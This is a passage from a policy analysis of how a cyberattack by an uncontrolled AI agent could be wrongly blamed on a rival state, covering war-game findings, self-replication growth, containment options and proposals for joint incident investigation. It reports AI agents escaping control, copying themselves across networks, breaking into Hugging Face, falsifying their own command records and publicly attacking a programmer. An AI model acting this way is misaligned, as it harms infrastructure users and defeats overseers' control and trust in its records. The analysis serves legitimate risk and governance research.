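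Public opinion seems to favour restraint as well. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which an enemy used cyber, conventional or nuclear means to cause comparable harm. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were about equally serious. This suggests that people see cyberattacks as a different kind of act, regardless of their effects.

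Survey respondents don't decide whether to go to war, and they answer without the pressure of a crisis. Schneider has also studied American war games held between 2011 and 2016. The players, who were officials and experts, were cautious too, and mostly launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had started.

### Deaths and military targets

Restraint may be weaker when an attack kills people. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for retaliation, which the researchers traced more to anger than to fear. The scenarios involved terrorists rather than a rival state, but a government whose citizens had died would probably face similar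 anger.

Whether a government retaliates may also depend on how the deaths happen. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a criminal cyberattack on a blood-testing company the year before had contributed to a patient's death. No government treated it as an act of war. The harm was indirect and took a year to become public. A rail collision or a chemical release on the night of an intrusion would be much harder to treat as only a crime.

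Governments have also kept the option of using force. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to devastating non-nuclear attacks, which Baliga and colleagues read as including cyberattacks. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first time a state had answered a cyber threat directly with military force. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the strike added little to the conflict. It also shows that restraint in responding to cyber operations offers less protection once fighting has started.

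### Intrusions that touch nuclear systems

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and give orders to nuclear forces. Some of this equipment also supports conventional military operations, an overlap that James Acton calls "entanglement" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. If an enemy attacked the satellites to win a conventional battle, American leaders might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike.

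Policy research on autonomous cyber agents compares three ways that an attack by such an agent might lead to a nuclear crisis.

| Target | Likely course |
|---|---|
| Banks, hospitals and other civilian systems | Governments would probably have time to calm things down |
| Ports and power grids | A state that deliberately caused this much damage would probably already be prepared for war |
| Military systems connected to nuclear command | The victim might fear a first strike and have very little time to check |

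The reasoning about ports and power grids assumes that somebody chose to do the damage. That assumption is false for a stray agent, which could shut down a port when neither state was prepared for war. The victim might still infer that the other state was prepared.

The danger is greatest in the third case because leaders would have so little time. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, American leaders would have to detect the launch, judge its purpose and decide whether to fire their own land-based missiles before losing them. Washington and Moscow have a direct communications link, which they extended in 2013 to cover serious cyber incidents, but the Kremlin said in 2024 that the link wasn't in use.

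States with good intelligence can try to keep their hackers away from an opponent's nuclear networks. An uncontrolled agent may not recognise those networks or have any reason to avoid them, and, according to the same policy research, the victim could blame a rival state. But the agent may have trouble reaching them. Senior American commanders have called the cyber threat to current nuclear command systems fairly minimal, partly because the old equipment has few connections to other systems. Modernisation is adding connections and commercial software, so this protection may weaken.

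Officers have caught false alarms by checking a second source. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Officers might catch a false warning produced by an intrusion in the same way. An intrusion that disabled the sensors would be more dangerous, because officers could not use them to check a warning and might mistake the outage for the start of an attack.

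### Catalytic war without a plotter

Cold War strategists worried that a third party might start a war between the superpowers. Herman Kahn discussed this possibility as "catalytic war" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In the usual scenario, a desperate country explodes a bomb in an American city and lets Washington blame Moscow. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article published the same year, Thomas Schelling argued that an accident or a trick can prompt a decision to fight but can't start a war by itself, because somebody still has to make that decision.

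Weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines, reduce this danger because a government that can retaliate later doesn't have to do so immediately. They protect less against a catalytic cyber incident if leaders fear that the intruder is about to cut them off from those weapons.

In *Catalytic Nuclear War in the Age of Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy* (2021), James Johnson updates the idea, arguing that AI could make it easier for terrorists or other third parties to deceive nuclear powers, for example with false information during a crisis. His third parties mostly want to cause trouble, but a rogue AI agent may have no such intent. Any one incident is then less likely to start a catalytic war, because an agent would produce a convincing provocation only by chance, while a plotter can choose the worst moment and plant evidence against the right suspect. But agents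 may cause many incidents, and the threat of punishment that discourages a plotter would not reduce their number, which makes such a war more likely.

### Repeated incidents and real retaliation

Most of the evidence for restraint concerns single incidents that ended, but a stray agent could keep coming back. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes an agent that spreads copies and fragments of itself over many networks. If defenders remove some, others can replace them, and nobody can be sure they are all gone. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that running a large model this way would be slow and difficult.

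A second intrusion should help analysts who have considered an AI, but it can make others more certain of a mistaken attribution. In the worked example, suppose the same intruder returns during the crisis and leaves similar traces. If these count as fresh evidence, analysts who have considered an AI lower the probability that the rival is responsible from 75% to about 45%, because such traces are much more typical of an AI agent. Analysts who never thought of an AI raise it from 89% to nearly 98%. The second incident is weaker evidence if the rival has automated its hacking, since all its intrusions might then look alike.

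Retaliation in cyberspace could make the mistake harder to undo. Suppose the victim responds to the port outage by breaking into the rival's electricity network. The rival discovers the intrusion, correctly attributes it and responds in kind. Both governments now have genuine evidence of a hostile campaign. If investigators later prove that a stray agent caused the port outage, that resolves only the original complaint. A mild response easily meets the threshold for retaliation, so this may be the most likely way for a wrongly blamed intrusion to escalate.

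Automatic retaliation would remove the delay during which someone might notice the mistake. Dubber and Lazar suggest that small states may want a "cyber dead hand", an AI system that attacks an enemy's infrastructure if the state loses its leaders or its connection to the outside world. A rogue agent that cut that connection might trigger it. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent.

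### Limits that human attackers chose

Victims mostly didn't use force, in part because attackers mostly gave them little reason to. The United States and China have each had opportunities to badly damage the other's economy but haven't done so, presumably because they feared retaliation and had little to gain. Since severe attacks are rare, the record contains little evidence about how victims respond to them.

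An uncontrolled agent has no such reasons to limit the damage, but many of its intrusions might still be milder than a state's. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about their test, and an agent that needs other people's computers has some reason to keep them working. But a state that enters a hospital network usually knows that it is a hospital and may decide to leave, while an agent might overload the same machines without knowing or caring what they do. An agent's worst intrusions could therefore be more harmful than a state's, even if its typical ones are less so, and the worst intrusions matter most to the risk of war.

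Governments can also infer a rival's intentions from the limits its hackers observe. If the hackers read files on a power company's computers but leave the power on, the victim may conclude that the rival doesn't want a fight yet. Both sides can learn from experience which targets are likely to provoke a strong response. An AI agent could break one of these limits by accident, and a government that had learned to interpret its rival's behaviour would have particular reason to think the rival had done so deliberately.

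NotPetya is the closest precedent, because it spread far beyond Ukraine and probably did more damage than its makers intended. The affected governments had months to investigate, and few expected a war with Russia in the summer of 2017.

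## What blaming a state does to the response against the AI

Even if the two states never fight, the AI agent keeps running while they argue. A government that blames another state by mistake prepares for the wrong opponent, and some of those preparations make the agent harder to stop later. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Smith and colleagues described the exercise in October 2025.

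### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. According to the report's table, the 50 participants included seven current or former government principals, ten current or former staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

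In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. Participants discussed the likely culprits and recommended a response. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

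What participants wanted to do depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response that participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner, needed at once |

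Smith and colleagues call these responses mutually incompatible. The conflict seems to be mainly between blaming China and blaming anyone else. A government that suspected terrorists would already be asking Beijing for help, so it could switch to fighting an AI agent fairly easily, but one that had started moving forces towards Taiwan would first have to convince Beijing that the mobilisation was a mistake.

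Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. An agent that kept spreading would probably cause further attacks, so it could draw a government deeper into a confrontation with a state that had no part in the attacks.

### Measures that suited every suspect

Participants looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

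They lacked the means to do much of this. They had no list of the infrastructure to disconnect first, and they doubted that the United States could shut down even selected systems on short notice. They also wanted:

- a quick way to analyse an AI system, find its owner, and tell an accident from an attack
- a way to strike back at the AI, with suggestions ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons
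- communications that the agents could not compromise, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care
- ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis
- a channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, set up beforehand
- a detailed response plan.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a framework for this kind of preparation. But a published framework is much less useful in a crisis than a plan that officials have rehearsed.

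Some of the no-regret measures may also depend on relations with the suspected state. Participants pointed out that many robotic systems come from abroad, so shutting them down could require help from foreign companies. Many civilian drones in the United States were made in China. If Washington had just accused Beijing of an act of war, it might not get that help, or might not trust a software update from a Chinese manufacturer.

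### What the exercise can establish

The exercise is poor evidence of how often officials would blame the wrong party. Participants knew they had come to an exercise about advanced AI, and the summary of the first turn includes the option of shutting down digital systems "to contain AI agents". They were much more likely to think of an AI than an official would be after getting a call about a port outage during a standoff. Smith and colleagues also don't say how many participants blamed China, or whether any group recommended using force.

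The exercise's second turn then settled who was to blame. Real officials would get the answer in pieces, perhaps from people they distrusted, and perhaps after making a public accusation they would have to withdraw, which nobody in the exercise had to do.

The organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs, and RAND analysts chose the main findings from notes of the discussions. A later RAND series about an AI-generated virus had ten runs and 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations in that series also depended on judgements about a few key issues. The exercises are designed to bring out such judgements, so it is not surprising that they mattered.

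The finding about incompatible responses is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many people held each view. Preparing to fight a country and asking for immediate access to its networks do interfere with each other. Smith and colleagues may slightly overstate the conflict, since rivals can cooperate on one problem while competing on others. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, although it took years and neither country was blaming the other for the disease.

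Two exercises from 2026 suggest that uncertainty also takes up officials' time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. No rival government was behind the attacks, and a standoff with one might well have made the debate longer.

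The other, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, took place in July 2026 at a Washington research organisation. Members of Congress defended American ports and transport during a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. CSIS argues that such a disruption can take up senior officials' attention while they work out whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. The exercise made Beijing the attacker by design, so nobody had to ask whether it was responsible. That suited a study of Chinese strategy, but officials who rehearse only that kind of crisis may be slower to suspect anything else.

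### The cost of a week's delay

Suppose an agent can copy itself, and the number of copies doubles every three days. In a week the number grows about fivefold (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). The table shows how the number of copies would change during delays of different lengths if nothing limited growth.

| Speed of copying | 1 day | 7 days | 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 days | 1.3 times | 5 times | 128 times |
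| Doubles every 6 days | 1.1 times | 2.2 times | 11 times |
| No copying | No change | No change | No change |

The delay does the most harm if it lets the AI spread to new machines faster than defenders can clean them. Suppose the number of copies grows by about 26% a day and defenders can clean 300 machines a day. If they start when there are 1,000 copies, about 260 new ones appear each day, so the total slowly falls. If they start a week later, there are about 5,000 copies and 1,300 new ones a day, so the total keeps rising. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a similar window, in which a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread widely enough to survive the loss of the machines it started on.

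Growth like this may not happen. An agent might not try to copy itself, and one that depends on a model on its developer's servers stops when the developer cuts it off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have depended on such a model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that some models could install working copies of an openly available model on other machines, but the targets were deliberately easy and undefended, and most of the models tested failed more often than they succeeded. The owners of machines powerful enough to run a large model may notice the load, and the number of such machines is limited, so even an agent that grew quickly at first would probably slow down as it ran out of them.

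Delay can do harm even if the agent doesn't copy itself. If the agent depends on a developer's servers, the best response may be to phone the developer, but nobody has a reason to do that while they think the intruder is a foreign intelligence service. In the meantime the developer may routinely delete the relevant logs, or start another test like the one that went wrong. The warning signs that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose would shorten the delay only if the developer noticed them and told somebody.

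The government might even encourage the developer to work faster. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and wanted plans for continuing to develop it during the crisis. This makes sense against a state's hackers, but if the agent came from one of the country's own laboratories, it could mean continuing the work that produced the agent.

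Politics could add to the delay once a domestic laboratory came under suspicion. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model the criminals were using, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. A government that had already accused a rival state would also have to admit that its accusation was wrong.

### How an accusation closes channels

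Governments trying to trace an agent across borders would need to compare logs, but sharing them would expose how a network is laid out, what its defenders can detect and which intrusions they have missed. A government might share its logs with a friendly country, or even with a wary rival, but probably not with a country that had just threatened it. Officials in the exercises run by Shamir and colleagues disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries. They also found that international negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

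A joint shutdown is harder still to arrange. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies, 600 in the victim's country and 400 in the rival's. If the victim deletes its 600 overnight but the other 400 keep doubling every three days, there will be 1,000 again in about four days. Gruetzemacher points out that dealing with a system that has spread globally requires either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. During a confrontation, a government that broke into the rival's data centres to delete the copies would appear to be launching a cyberattack. If it instead asked the rival to switch those data centres off, the rival might suspect a trick.

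An accusation also makes a rival's warning less believable. Suppose the rival reports that it has found the same intruder in its own networks and thinks a stray AI is responsible. In the crisis version of the earlier example, the analysts put the probability that the rival is guilty at 75%. The table uses invented figures for how often a guilty or innocent rival would send this warning.

| When the warning arrives | Chance that an innocent rival sends it | Chance that a guilty rival sends it | Probability of guilt afterwards |
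|---|---|---|---|
| Before an accusation | 80% | 20% | 43% |
| After an accusation | 80% | 60% | 69% |

A rival state's warning about the rogue agent is stronger evidence of innocence if it comes before anyone has accused that state. A guilty rival has little reason to draw attention to the intrusion before it is accused, but it needs an excuse afterwards. An innocent rival that finds the agent early therefore does better to report it at once than to wait until it is accused. It may still hesitate, because the warning would reveal that its own networks had been open to an intruder.

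These effects depend on how the victim responds to its suspicion. If it keeps the suspicion private and asks the rival for an explanation, the two states can still share information later. Mobilisation is harder to undo than a public accusation, because the rival may respond by moving its own forces.

### How much of the defence can go ahead anyway

Much of what it takes to stop an intruder doesn't depend on who sent it. Staff can change stolen passwords, patch the flaws it used and disconnect infected machines, as Hugging Face did a week before it learned whose agents had broken in. Gruetzemacher lists the usual steps in managing an incident as detection, verification, response and recovery, with no separate step for naming a culprit. He also argues that the response should still work when detection and verification work badly.

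Routine defences can greatly reduce the harm from a mistaken accusation. If they lengthened the agent's doubling time from three days to six, it would grow 2.2-fold during a week's delay instead of fivefold. If defenders removed copies faster than new ones appeared, the number of copies would fall even while officials were blaming the wrong state. Blaming a state might also speed up the response, because ministers who believe that a foreign military has hacked the power grid will probably find money and staff more quickly than ministers who hear that a software test has gone wrong.

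Suspecting a rival state changes where defenders look for intrusions and what they do when they find one. They will concentrate on ports, power grids and military networks, but a self-copying agent may be using a university's computers because these can run its model. Counterintelligence officers sometimes leave a spy's access open to learn what the spy wants, which would give such an agent more time to spread. They may also keep the technical details secret, so the AI developers and cloud companies that could have recognised the agent would not see them.

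Drastic measures depend much more than mild ones on knowing the cause. Gruetzemacher divides containment into three classes. The mildest disrupts no more than a single data centre, the next shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He thinks using the most severe class requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, because a shutdown could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

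Even the middle class of responses would be very hard to authorise if a government mistakenly believed that an enemy state was attacking. Shutting down a large part of the country's computing power might stop an AI agent, but a government expecting an invasion would need those computers to coordinate its defence. Its officials could reasonably object that a shutdown would help the enemy.

Mistakenly blaming a state could also lead governments to end containment too early. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting emergency measures before removing the AI would return everyone to the situation before containment. Suppose the accused state, innocent but frightened, agrees to stop all hacking of its rival, and the victim reconnects its networks in return. Both governments might think they had ended the crisis while surviving copies of the AI started to spread again.

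## Shared, independent and joint investigation of cyber and AI incidents

Two governments that no longer believe each other might still accept the findings of an investigator they both trust. Proposals for investigating cyber and AI incidents differ mainly in who would investigate: private experts, allied governments, an international organisation, or the two rivals together.

### A body without governments

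*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), proposed a standing organisation to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. The organisation would include companies, researchers and other private experts but exclude governments, and it would leave any punishment to others. The study reviewed well-known attacks and found that investigators shared no standard method or scale of confidence. The public also distrusted governments' accusations, which often had political motives and rested on secret evidence.

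The summary published as *Stateless Attribution Toward International Accountability in Cyberspace* (2017) describes a consortium that would start work when a victim asked for help and agreed to cooperate. Its members would judge the evidence and release their findings for public review. Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber Attribution Org* (2017) quotes the study as calling broad membership "across geopolitical lines" crucial because it would reduce political influence on the findings. For an AI incident, the investigators would probably have to include both Chinese and American experts.

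The main objection is that private experts have no spies or intercepted messages. Davis and colleagues accept that this would sometimes keep their consortium from reaching a confident answer, but point out that private researchers have solved many cases without secret sources. That reply is stronger for a stray AI agent, because the best evidence is likely to be in the developer's records, but weaker if the question is whether a government secretly ordered the intrusion.

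Companies could also capture the consortium. Microsoft paid for the study, and CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution* reports that Microsoft had earlier proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The study discusses funding only briefly and leaves many details to the future members. Large AI developers would be obvious funders and members, but one of them might be responsible for the incident under investigation. The consortium could exclude a company from any case involving its own models, though it would still need that company's logs.

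Davis and colleagues set no deadline for a finding. Kaspersky took 27 days to publish proof that the Olympic Destroyer evidence was forged, and a group whose members had to agree might well take longer.

### Governments acting together

Allied governments already make joint accusations about cyberattacks. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries. The European Union, the United States, Britain and others blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. Each government can contribute secret intelligence to such a statement, but one ally may have supplied most of it, and governments that rely on the same report have not confirmed its findings independently.

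In the EU, each member state decides for itself whom to blame for an incident, but sanctions normally require all members to agree. One member can therefore block a response, but a doubtful member can also ask for better evidence before agreeing. The first EU cyber sanctions, in July 2020, covered several attacks, including NotPetya, which had spread three years earlier. ORF America's *Background Paper No. 18* recommends that governments publish clear evidence for their accusations, which would help outsiders tell whether a government that supports an accusation reached its own conclusion or repeated another's.

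The EU has also shown how to complain about an intrusion without accusing a government of ordering it. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The EU said the attacks came from Chinese territory and urged China not to allow its territory to be used in this way. A victim that has traced an AI agent to a foreign data centre could use similar wording while it looks for the operator.

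The United Nations includes both accusing and accused states, but it has no investigators for cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed on voluntary norms, one of which asks governments to consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. All member states endorsed these norms in 2021. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that experience since 2015 has shown that agreeing on norms is not enough.

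The UN working group on cyber norms finished its work in July 2025, and its members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, due to begin in 2026. The forum decides by consensus, so an accused government could block a finding against itself. A UN directory of national contact points, opened in 2024, may be more useful in the first hours of a crisis. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that cyber norms and confidence-building measures assume that someone intended the action, which may not be true when an autonomous system carried it out.

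### The chemical attacks in Syria

The inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria are a good test of whether an international finding can bind a government that rejects it. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and Islamic State for others.

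On 26 October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. Impurities in the sarin matched a chemical from Syria's stockpile, which Syria had declared and given up under international supervision. Russia and Syria rejected the conclusion and complained that the team had not visited the town. In October and November Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the team's mandate, and the team closed.

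OPCW members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In January 2023 its new team blamed the Syrian air force for an attack on Douma in April 2018. Syria refused to cooperate, so the investigators relied on samples, witnesses, images and other data. OPCW members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after an earlier finding, but President Bashar al-Assad's government never accepted responsibility.

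The findings also came too late to affect the first military response. American missiles struck a Syrian air base three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack, more than six months before the report. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets within a week of the Douma attack, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site.

Still, the inquiries produced a detailed record that other governments could use even though Syria rejected it. Investigators could compare the sarin with Syria's stockpile because they already had information about it. Investigators of an AI incident would similarly benefit from developer logs secured before anyone made an accusation.

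### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a day before China published its own. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are nearly identical except that the American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

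The two governments had discussed something close to the opening scenario. Before the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). But Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI and had mostly discussed what to call it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Neither government defined an incident or explained how the channel would work.

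Bessent added on 10 November that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes.

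Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the reported results did not include rules for the channel. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump also rejected any global regulation of AI at the summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), so the United States is unlikely to support an international inspectorate for now.

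In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests one trigger for an alert could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report such incidents, then agree on a threshold and hire technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more alerts than Chan's, but they would come earlier, possibly before anyone had blamed a government.

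A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange messages every week might be more likely to keep talking than ministers who speak only in emergencies. They could also exchange hashes and server addresses without revealing how their governments found the intruder. Triolo thinks the channel could survive a period of tension if both sides protect sensitive information.

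The two governments could later add a joint inquiry, like the one Britain and Russia held after the Dogger Bank shooting. That would be difficult because, according to a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, the two countries differ even on where their dispute about public attribution began.

| Who investigates | What evidence goes in | Who judges it | Likely speed |
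|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium without states | Victims' records and private research | Its members, then the public | Weeks or longer |
| Allied governments | Shared intelligence and forensic evidence | Each government | Weeks to years |
| International inspectors, as in Syria | Samples, witnesses, images and states' records | The inspectors; member states decide what to do | Months to years |
| The two rivals | Whatever each chooses to send | Each side separately | Possibly hours for an alert; unknown for an inquiry |

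Only the channel could work fast enough for the first night of a crisis. A warning sent through it might be false, but even a doubtful one could give officials a reason to check with AI developers before retaliating.

### Logs, reports and access

Any of these investigators would have trouble if the developer had deleted its records. Developers would need to keep timestamped records of the agent's instructions, the commands it ran and the replies it received. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, mention proposals for cryptographic agent identities and action logs that an outsider could audit. The security firm Irregular, in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, argues for recording sequences of actions, since a single step may look harmless, and for sharing unusual patterns between companies and governments.

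Ordinary logs are easy to change afterwards. A developer could guard against this by hashing each hour's log and sending the hash to an outside body. Each new hash would also cover the previous one, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to change every later hash. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents but could later check whether a log was the original. It could not tell whether the original was accurate, and OpenAI's agents had already learned to falsify some of their own command records.

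Reporting laws have a different weakness. California's SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Gomez and colleagues note that even the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) counts under SB 53 only if it causes death, injury or property damage. They argue for mandatory reporting partly because developers have the least incentive to tell anyone. But a report to California does not warn a port in China, so the home government would also need a duty to pass it on.

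Outside investigators need access as well as records. METR and Redwood's researchers could examine OpenAI's agents only because the company let them. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a stronger right of access. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The accused state may not refuse, although it can cover equipment and restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. No state is known to have requested one. Governments may fear that others will use the same power against them. A laboratory's model weights would be even harder to protect during an inspection than physical equipment.

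Agreeing on what should trigger a warning seems more achievable. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish workers had detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted a convention requiring states to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that might affect them. A state can give this warning without establishing who was at fault.

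### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to define such triggers for AI. Their procedure sorts an incident into "escalate", which means countries need to coordinate, "alert", which means they should share information or help, and "discard". It asks about the following:

1. whether AI helped to cause the incident
2. whether existing rules exclude it, for example because the AI was military
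3. whether it involved help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, or loss of developer control
4. whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents
5. what harm it caused, and how severe that was
6. whether containment requires other countries
7. whether permanent damage in one country affects others
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider danger.

The third criterion leads to immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt. It resembles the World Health Organization's rule that governments must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because officials can rarely determine it at the start and don't need it to decide whether to warn others. Omitting it is probably the most useful part of the design for the misattribution problem, because two governments could exchange a warning while they still disagreed about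 who had sent the intruder.

The table gives the results for the ten test incidents.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| GTG-1002's espionage with Claude | Escalate |
| Mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| A coding agent's public attack on a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
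| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a future school shooter's conversations | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by the GRU | Escalate |
| Propaganda planted in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best for sudden, serious incidents in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that built up gradually. The deepfakes were escalated only after the researchers counted many small incidents together, and their severity scale had no good way to add up different kinds of harm.

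Of the ten cases, the coding agent comes closest to an agent without a sponsor. Nobody had identified its operator or underlying model, but the incident still produced an alert, so the procedure can work without attribution. The ricin plot is a less encouraging precedent, since the researchers discarded it partly because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Officials investigating an unexplained port outage could stop at the same first question, whether AI was involved. To prevent this, the procedure would need to send "possible AI" cases to technical staff rather than close them.

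The military exclusion is also a problem, because an escaped military agent would be especially dangerous. Gomez and colleagues based the exclusion on existing laws, many of which leave out military systems. They designed the criteria and judged the results themselves, so the test shows where the procedure might fail but not how often it would succeed. None of the ten incidents was a break-in by an agent like the one at Hugging Face. Officials might have escalated that break-in at once if they read "loss of developer control" broadly, but under the strict definition they might only have issued an alert, since OpenAI could still stop its agents.

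### Technical, operational and command attribution

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels of attribution to decide who is responsible for an autonomous cyber operation, and success at one level does not establish the next. Technical attribution means determining whose system carried out the operation. Operational attribution means finding a record of the unit or commander who authorised and activated the system. Command attribution means determining whether that commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would commit, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use.

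| Operation | Technical | Operational | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Strong | Not established | Not established |
| NotPetya | Resolved | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Volt Typhoon | Weak | Undocumented | Cannot be resolved |

These are the paper's judgements about three cases, none of which was the work of a rogue AI agent. The paper treats Volt Typhoon as the most AI-intensive of the three, but the main public reports on the group don't establish this.

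The framework is still useful because it separates a system's origin from an order to use it. Investigators might show that an agent came from a Chinese laboratory but find no record that anyone deployed it against a port. However, the paper formally defines technical attribution as requiring that the system was under the state's effective control. When a system may have escaped, control is the main question, and this definition makes investigators answer it in the first step. They would do better to establish which developer built the system and where it ran, then examine control separately.

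Malik and colleagues add a fourth level, in which a government notifies a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system. A committee with a complete list of these systems could say whether a particular agent was on it. Of the six oversight bodies in the paper, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, and China has no comparable institution. A rival might also dismiss the committee's statement as part of a cover-up.

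### The believable denial

A government that says "our AI escaped" may be telling the truth, may have ordered the intrusion and prepared the excuse, or may have let an agent escape and left it running because the results were useful. Good technical attribution would identify the same agent in all three cases.

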